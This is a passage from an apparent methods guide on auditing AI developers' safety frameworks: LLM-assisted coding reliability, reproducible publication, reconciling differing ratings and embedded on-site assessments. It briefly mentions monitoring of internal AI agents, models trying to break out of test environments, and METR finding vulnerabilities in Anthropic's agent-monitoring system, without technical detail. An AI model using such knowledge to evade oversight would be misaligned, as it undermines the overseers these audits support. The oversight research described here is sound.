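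The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tended to overstate coverage when a document contained governance-related language, and it advises readers to treat the scores as indicating broad patterns. An older page, the Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, says that the model misinterpreted "governance failure" so badly that the risk's high ranking was unusable. The team is relying on spot-checks while a systematic validation study is under way.

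The mistake is understandable because a document that only sets up an oversight committee uses much of the same vocabulary as one that warns about weak oversight. Under the scoring rules published by Hung and colleagues, a description of governance structures counts only if the document explains how they might fail. Even so, the labels show governance failure in 267 of the 684 documents (39%), more than any other risk except security vulnerabilities. Federal authors may worry about weak oversight this often, but given the earlier problems, someone should check a sample by hand before relying on the figure.

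Hung and colleagues also number fraud as 4.2 and cyberattacks and weapons as 4.3, the reverse of the order in the MIT repository. If only the headings were swapped, the counts are unaffected. If the data were swapped too, the 160 documents they count for fraud belong to cyberattacks and weapons, and the 112 they count for cyberattacks and weapons belong to fraud. Storing each category's name with its number would prevent this ambiguity.

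### Discussing a risk and requiring a test

The MIT project scores each document's coverage of each risk on a three-point scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1, none | The document doesn't mention the risk |
| 2, minimal | It mentions the risk in a few sentences at most, without specific mitigations or governance measures |
| 3, good | It explicitly describes comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more |

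The scale measures how substantially a document discusses a risk, not whether it requires an evaluation. Halden, the invented developer, promises in one sentence to test every model for biological weapons and cyber offence before release. That sentence is too short and lacks the detail needed for a 3. If Halden added a page on loss of control, with a research programme, a timetable and a review board, the document might well get a 3 for that risk even if Halden didn't promise to test any model for it.

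A coder who reads only the passages about manipulation would miss general clauses that cover it. For example, the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to evaluate every systemic risk they identify, and this duty applies to manipulation even though the clause doesn't mention it.

Hung and colleagues describe their measure as "documentary attention", partly because their documents include proposals that never became law. They also say that extensive coverage doesn't guarantee effective governance.

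*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a scale closer to what an audit needs. It distinguishes mentions of a risk from substantive provisions, and identifies which provisions have enforcement. Across 21 governance instruments and eight risk domains, 58% of the combinations had no mention of the risk, 30% had only a mention, 10% had substantive provisions and 2% also had enforcement. But a provision could be a ban or a reporting duty, so auditors still have to check separately whether the text requires anyone to evaluate a model for the risk.

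### Company documents in *Unmitigated?*

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) combined a language model with much more human checking. They examined 200 of the world's largest listed companies to find which of the MIT repository's 24 risks the companies publicly acknowledge. They gathered 539 documents, searched them for 165 terms such as "deepfake" and "red teaming", and extracted 7,085 passages of text around the matches.

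GPT-5.2 first decided whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk and, if so, then identified which of the 24 risks. It had to supply a quotation as evidence for each risk. Human coders independently labelled a random sample of 500 passages, stratified to include passages with and without a risk.

| Stage | Measure | Model and human | Human and human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage acknowledge a risk? | Cohen's kappa | 0.64–0.88 | 0.43–0.72 |
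| Which risks does it acknowledge? | Mean Jaccard similarity | 0.51–0.76 | 0.48–0.64 |

Jaccard similarity suits passages that can have several labels. It is the number of labels both coders assigned, divided by the number that at least one of them assigned. If a person marks discrimination and fraud, and the model marks discrimination, fraud and privacy, the similarity is two-thirds.

The model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, or better, which is a good reason to let it do a first reading. This doesn't prove that the model was more accurate, because one eccentric coder would lower the agreement in every human pair that included them but in only one of the model's pairs. A kappa of only 0.43 between human coders on whether a company acknowledges any risk at all also suggests that coders would often disagree about subtler questions, such as whether "where appropriate"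 cancels a promise to test.

Saeri and colleagues had a human make the final decision for each company and risk. That person reviewed all the model's classifications, with access to the quotations, the passages and the original documents, so a false positive could enter the results only if the reviewer approved it.

This review was less likely to catch what the model had missed. If a company described a risk without using any of the 165 terms, the search might not extract the passage, and if the model wrongly found no risk in a passage, the reviewer had no classification to check. Such misses matter because the main finding is that 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risks. As precautions, Saeri and colleagues had a person scan the documents that a model had recommended excluding, and they invited 178 companies to correct the record, although only 16 responded.

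They also tried to match each company's mitigations to risks, much as a coverage audit matches evaluations to risks. They gave up because companies rarely provided enough detail. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some mitigation, but readers usually couldn't tell which risk it was for.

### Agreement with a consensus answer

Prandi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort benchmark questions. On their sample of 597 questions, its kappa against the expert labels was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, higher than GPT-4.1 (0.67 and 0.74) and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.69 and 0.77).

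These figures compare the model with a finished answer key. The experts double-coded only 20% of the sample, about 119 questions, and resolved their disagreements by discussion. For the other 478 or so questions, the answer key seems to be one expert's opinion. Prandi and colleagues don't report in their main text how often the experts agreed before discussion, so the model's kappa of 0.82 is hard to judge. If the experts' kappa was 0.95, the model was clearly worse than a second expert, but if it was 0.70, the categories were unclear and the agreed answers would not reflect that.

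Agreement with the key also can't show that the key is right. If the experts and the model all assume that an ordinary exam question tests for hallucination because a wrong answer is a false statement, kappa will be high even though the label is doubtful.

An overall kappa can also hide errors confined to one source. Humanity's Last Exam supplied only 30 of the 597 questions, so Gemini could have mislabelled most of those 30 without losing much agreement overall. Prandi and colleagues also used the same sample to choose the best of three models, so its score is probably slightly too high. Testing the model on a new sample and reporting agreement for each category and benchmark would address both problems.

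### A procedure for a small audit

For a single framework, two people should simply read the whole text. A model becomes useful when there are more documents than they can both read closely. Two analysts with twelve frameworks could work like this:

1. Write the codebook and test it on two frameworks, revising the rules after each round.
2. Independently code every named risk in three other frameworks, save the labels, and only then discuss them.
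3. Give the model all twelve frameworks in overlapping passages, including passages without any obvious keyword. Ask first whether the passage commits anyone to evaluate a model, then for which risks and how firmly. Require an exact quotation, and use a simple script to confirm that it appears in the document.
4. Compare the model's labels with each analyst's original labels for the three frameworks. If the instructions to the model need changing, use the two pilot frameworks to improve them, then double-code another framework for a fair test.
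5. Have one analyst check every requirement that the model reports, and have the other review the doubtful ones.
6. Look for requirements that the model missed.

The last two steps guard against missed gaps and false ones. The auditor can miss a gap if the model labels a test of safeguards as a test of a dangerous capability. If the model fails to detect a requirement, the auditor reports a gap that doesn't exist and accuses a developer unfairly.

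Checking a random sample of the passages that the model marked as empty is a good start on step 6, but it can't rule out missed requirements. If an analyst reads 100 of these passages and finds no requirement, the model could still have missed one in up to about 3% of them overall. If the twelve frameworks contain 1,000 such passages, that could mean up to about 30 missed requirements.

The analyst therefore also needs to check each apparent gap by searching the full document for other names for the risk and for words such as "evaluate", "test", "assess" and "measure", reading any general clause that covers all models or all risks, and following references to other documents.

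Adding more models does not make up for leaving out a relevant document. In *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (2026), three models scored 34 files of instructions for AI agents on a five-point scale. Some files did little more than direct the reader to another document, and these scored 0 when read alone but between 2.0 and 3.5 when the other document was included. Three models that read only the first file could agree perfectly and all miss the rules in the second. The panel was not designed as a formal test of reliability, according to the paper.

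The search is manageable because it is limited to risks that appear to have no required test. If twelve frameworks name five risks each and half of the 60 risks appear to have no such test, there are 30 to check. At 20 minutes each, that takes ten hours.

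## Publishing an audit that outsiders can repeat

To repeat a coverage audit, a second analyst needs the table of results, the documents as they stood on the day of the audit, the rules for reading them, and the reason for each judgement.

### The files a second analyst needs

| File | Contents | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Archived documents | A copy of each framework, with its version number, effective date and download date | The second analyst reads a newer version and finds sentences that the first never saw |
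| Codebook | The rule for each label, with examples of hard cases | The analysts treat "where appropriate" differently and can't tell why their labels differ |
| List of claims | Every passage that places a risk inside or outside the scope | The analysts count different numbers of risks, so their coverage ratios aren't comparable |
| Evidence for each judgement | A quotation, its location and a reason | Checking one label means rereading the whole framework and guessing at the first analyst's reasoning |
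| Crosswalk | The requirement that matches each risk, and the type of match | A proxy, such as a biology test for chemical weapons, looks like a direct test |
| Unresolved disagreements | Both analysts' original labels and their reasons | Doubtful verdicts look as certain as obvious ones |
| Calculation files | A spreadsheet or code with every weight | Nobody can tell a typing error from a different weighting |
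| Model prompts | The exact instructions, the model's name and version, and its answers | Nobody can rerun the model's part of the work or find out why it missed a passage |

Some developers make versions easy to identify. Anthropic prints a version number and effective date on the cover of its Responsible Scaling Policy and includes a changelog that goes back to September 2023. But a document can take effect before the public sees it. Anthropic released an update to its noncompliance reporting policy to staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly in March. An auditor should record both the date a document took effect and the date it was published.

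The Systemic Risk Index is a good example of how to publish model prompts. Emmerson and colleagues name the model they used to rewrite test questions and print the instructions they gave it. A reader who suspects that the rewriting changed a question's meaning can check those instructions. The team also released its code, data and mappings so that others can rerun the evaluations. A rerun may still give different numbers because companies update their models, so an auditor should also save the models' original answers.

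### SaferAI's published evidence

SaferAI's study of twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria provides an example of a thorough evidence file. For each of the 780 company-criterion pairs, Stelling and colleagues publish a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. The reasoning and suggestions total more than 100,000 words, or about 130 per pair.

A coverage audit is more useful if it suggests improvements. If a framework names a risk but doesn't require a test for it, the auditor can draft the missing requirement. This helps the developer and also checks the codebook. If the auditor can't write a requirement that would change the verdict, the codebook's rule is probably too vague.

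Readers can check some of SaferAI's arithmetic from the main table alone. Each overall score is the average of the four dimension scores, and these averages match all twelve published totals to within rounding. Readers can also find slips. Stelling and colleagues give Amazon 10% for having a management committee on risk in one passage, but in another they give 0% to every company except G42 and Meta. The difference is trivial, but readers would need the full table of scores to tell which figure went into the total.

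The team reviewed and revised its scores until "disagreements were minimal". This catches mistakes and keeps one company from being scored more harshly than another, but readers can't tell from a final score whether anyone disputed it. Having two people score a sample independently before the review would provide a record of where they disagreed.

SaferAI's help with G42's framework was a conflict of interest. Stelling and colleagues disclose it in their list of companies and again next to the overall results, where G42 comes third with 24%. G42 got 90% for its risk committee, while no other company got more than 25%. It also got 90% for external audits, the highest score of any company.

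Readers can check the basis for these scores, even if they dispute the exact numbers, because the evidence is public. G42's framework names the four officers on its governance board and commits to annual external audits. A conflict of interest could also raise a company's score even if every scorer were impartial, because advisers who know the criteria can help the company write a framework that meets them. An auditor in SaferAI's position could ask an outside analyst to code that one framework from scratch.

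### Why ratings of the same company differ

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, a website run by Zach Stein-Perlman, both gave Google DeepMind 20%, but SaferAI gives Meta 21% and AI Lab Watch gives it 5%. (By 13 July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025) had DeepMind at 21%, which is a reason to date any rating one quotes.) Someone who saw only these numbers might conclude that one project had made a serious mistake about Meta.

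Research on other ratings suggests how to investigate why audits differ. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2019) examines why agencies disagree when they rate companies on environmental, social and governance issues. It maps the agencies' methods onto one set of categories so that the sources of disagreement can be separated. Measurement (how agencies assess the same thing) accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope (what they choose to rate) for 38%, and weight (how much each item counts) for 6%.

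Scope explains much of the gap for Meta and DeepMind. AI Lab Watch publishes its weights, so readers can work out where DeepMind's lead of about 16 points comes from. Risk assessment contributes 7.6 points and support for safety research 3.9, together about 70% of the lead. SaferAI doesn't score safety research.

AI Lab Watch scores whether companies run good evaluations, while SaferAI scores what their frameworks commit them to, so their scores for risk assessment can differ without contradicting each other. AI Lab Watch gives Meta 1%, and SaferAI gives it 27% for "risk analysis and evaluation". Meta could promise more than DeepMind and still do less. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta makes more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring after release, while DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

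A third rating supports this explanation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives DeepMind a C overall and Meta a D+. For safety frameworks alone, it gives DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, so most of the gap disappears when the grades cover only the kind of document SaferAI scored.

SaferAI's ranking of Meta above DeepMind is fragile. The unrounded scores probably differ by less than one point, and raising DeepMind from 25% to 50% on two criteria of average weight would roughly close the gap. It is safer to conclude that the two frameworks score about the same.

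A replication fails when analysts ask the same question about the same version of a document, follow the same codebook, and still reach different verdicts. None of the differences described above meets that definition. If two audits disagree, the auditors should first compare the documents they read, then their questions, and then their weights, before attributing any remaining disagreement to judgement.

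Berg and colleagues also found that a rater's overall view of a company influenced the company's scores in specific categories. An analyst who admires Anthropic, for example, might read the vaguer sentences in its framework generously. Auditors can guard against this by coding one risk at a time across all the companies, instead of finishing one company before starting the next.

### Five verdicts

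Percentages can also seem more precise than the judgements behind them. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post announcing AI Lab Watch's current scorecard, Stein-Perlman says he mostly sees the scorecard as a collection of information. A commenter asked what a score of 37% would mean. On the site, he writes that he endorses "the words more than the numbers" because the scores and weights are largely judgement calls.

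A coverage audit can put the words first by giving each risk one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Named and required | The developer names the risk and firmly commits to evaluating it | Cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
| Named with discretion | The developer promises an evaluation but keeps a condition that lets it decline | Cyber offence at Halden, the invented developer, if it promised tests only "where appropriate" |
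| Named without required evaluation | The developer names the risk but offers only research, permission to test, or nothing | Loss of control at Halden |
| Excluded with a reason | The developer says that it leaves the risk out, and why | Nuclear and radiological risks at Cohere |
| Not mentioned | The developer's documents don't name the risk | Unlawful surveillance at Halden |

The first three verdicts apply to risks that the developer claims to address, so those risks make up the denominator of the coverage ratio. The last two describe the framework's scope, and an auditor can use "not mentioned" only with a list of risks from outside the framework. If a developer excludes a risk without explaining why, the auditor should write "excluded, no reason given".

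### A complete finding

A finding on long-range autonomy in OpenAI's framework could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Long-range autonomy |
| Document | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2, 15 April 2025; no later version found by late November 2026 |
| Claim | One of five Research Categories, which are "areas of capability that could pose risks of severe harm" |
| Closest requirement | "every covered model undergoes the suite of Scalable Evaluations" |
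| Verdict | Named without required evaluation |
| Reason | OpenAI promises to measure its Tracked Categories at each covered deployment, and autonomy isn't one of them. For autonomy it promises work on threat models and on ways to measure the ability, which it could do without testing any particular model |
| Confidence | Medium: OpenAI doesn't list every test in the suite, so it could argue that some of them cover autonomy |
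| Other documents | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes autonomy in its tiers for loss of control and needs a separate finding |
| Company's reply | None requested for this illustration; OpenAI has commented publicly on a related passage |
| Suggested change | "Before each covered deployment, we will test the model for long-range autonomy." |

The audit should also define its confidence ratings. Confidence could be high if both analysts independently chose the same verdict and the passage has only one reasonable reading, medium if a reasonable reader could defend another verdict, and low if the analysts still disagree after discussing it.

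Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law GPT-5.3-Codex AI model watchdog claims* (2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI followed its own framework for GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required safeguards against misalignment for this model and that OpenAI didn't seem to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous". It said the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked.

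OpenAI's reply doesn't answer the finding, because that dispute was about safeguards, not tests. But the reply makes the finding more important, because if OpenAI's reading is right, whether a model needs these safeguards depends partly on an ability that the framework doesn't require OpenAI to test.

OpenAI published its clarification in the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card. An auditor should quote the clarification as the company's reply but keep the verdict on the framework unchanged. Someone who reads only the framework will still find the ambiguous sentence, and OpenAI could interpret it differently for another model.

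### Wording an absence

"No requirement found in this version" is the strongest claim a search of a framework can support. "OpenAI doesn't test for long-range autonomy" is a claim about the company's conduct and needs different evidence. Even "OpenAI has no requirement to test for it" goes too far, because the company may have unpublished internal rules. The auditor should also list the documents searched, the search terms, and the date of the search.

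The *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores how open AI developers are, uses similarly careful wording. It prints Meta's own statements beside the score for each indicator and marks missing information as "Not disclosed". That label describes what Meta has published and leaves open what Meta knows or does.

Careful wording helps only if readers notice it, and the user survey of the Systemic Risk Index suggests that many don't. The participants explored the dashboard freely and then rated 13 statements about it from 1 to 5. These are some of the results:

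| Statement about | People who answered 4 or 5 |
|---|---|
| Understanding what the score represents | 20 of 21 |
| Finding the sources, methods and limitations | 15 of 21 |
| Understanding missing evidence | 12 of 21 |
| Whether a total score is enough to call an organisation safe | 12 of 21 |
| Understanding what the score does not represent | 10 of 21 |

Emmerson and colleagues used a small convenience sample. They measured only what people said they understood, and some of the ten may have been wrong. The result is still a useful warning, because the team designed the dashboard to make its assumptions visible. More people said they could find the limitations than said they understood what the score leaves out, so a separate page of limitations probably isn't enough.

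The auditor should put the main limitation beside each verdict, such as "This verdict covers only what the framework requires. OpenAI may have run other tests." For totals, "three of eight named risks have a required test" is harder to misread than "37.5% coverage". Before publishing, the auditor could show the page to a few outsiders and ask whether it proves that OpenAI never tested for autonomy. Because that question has a right answer, it would reveal more than asking people whether they understood the page.

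### Replies and corrections

Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. In a coverage audit, the auditor can simply send each company its draft findings with the quotations, set a deadline, and ask for any passage that the analysts missed or misquoted.

How the auditor should respond depends on what the company sends back:

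- If it points to a requirement that the analysts missed, they correct the verdict and search the other frameworks for similar wording.
- If it says that it meant something else, they publish the explanation and keep the verdict, perhaps with lower confidence.
- If it says that it already runs the test, they record this as a claim about conduct, since the framework still doesn't require the test.
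- If it revises the framework, they keep the old verdict for the old version and add a new one.

If a company doesn't reply, the auditor should write "no reply by the deadline", because silence doesn't mean the company accepts the finding.

Errors will still turn up after publication. The auditor should log each correction with its date, the old and new verdicts, the reason and any change to the totals. Replacing the old verdict without a record would confuse anyone who had already quoted it.

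### Repeating the audit after a revision

An audit can go out of date quickly, as SaferAI's did when Anthropic rewrote its policy. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For a coverage audit, the main assumption is that the developer still uses the same version of its framework, so a new version should lead to a new audit. If OpenAI publishes the new Preparedness Framework that Constantin reported on, every verdict on version 2 will need checking.

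A script can compare the two versions and show which of the audit's quotations have changed. The analysts still need to recheck verdicts whose quotations are unchanged. For example, if OpenAI kept its sentence on testing every "covered" model but narrowed the definition of "covered", the promise would be weaker. The analysts also need to reread the whole document for newly named risks.

The codebook should stay the same for the first pass, so that any difference in the results comes from the framework. When SaferAI switched from grading all public documents to grading frameworks alone, for example, a company's score could have changed even if its practices hadn't. If the analysts want to improve a rule, they should apply the new rule to both versions of the framework.

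The new audit should list every verdict that changed, even if the coverage ratio stays the same. For example, if OpenAI moved long-range autonomy into its Tracked Categories, the verdict would change from "named without required evaluation" to "named and required".

### What only someone inside the company can check

System cards only partly show whether a developer ran the tests it promised. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation or reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Outsiders also can't verify what developers say about newer safety measures. For example, in November 2026, OpenAI said that it monitors its frontier models in most settings, "including all internal deployments that use tools", and that it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their test environments.

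*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would usually work in the developer's offices, where they could inspect its systems, interview staff and read internal documents. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and food production.

METR carried out the first such assessment of an AI developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis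 to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting more such assessments.

Embedded assessors could answer many of the questions that a coverage audit leaves open:

| Question from the public audit | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|
| Did Halden skip its cyber test, or leave it out of the system card? | The test logs and the original results |
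| When did xAI last test a model for manipulation? | The record of evaluations for each model |
| Does OpenAI's suite of automated tests include autonomy? | The list of tests and their code |
| How often does a company decide that a test isn't "appropriate"? | Internal decisions, and interviews with the people who made them |

Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on them, and the alignment of models. They want the assessments to expand, but comparing the framework with the tests that the developer ran isn't yet a priority. This comparison would probably add little work, since evaluators would already have access to assessment results and staff.

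The value to the public depends on what the evaluators may publish. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. This would be a change for the twelve companies whose frameworks SaferAI studied, which all scored 0% for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

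Outsiders can't repeat an embedded assessment as they can a public audit, because the evidence is confidential, so readers have to trust the evaluators. A company could reduce this problem by giving a second organisation the same access to check a sample of the findings. The coverage audit would help by giving both teams the same public list of promises to check.
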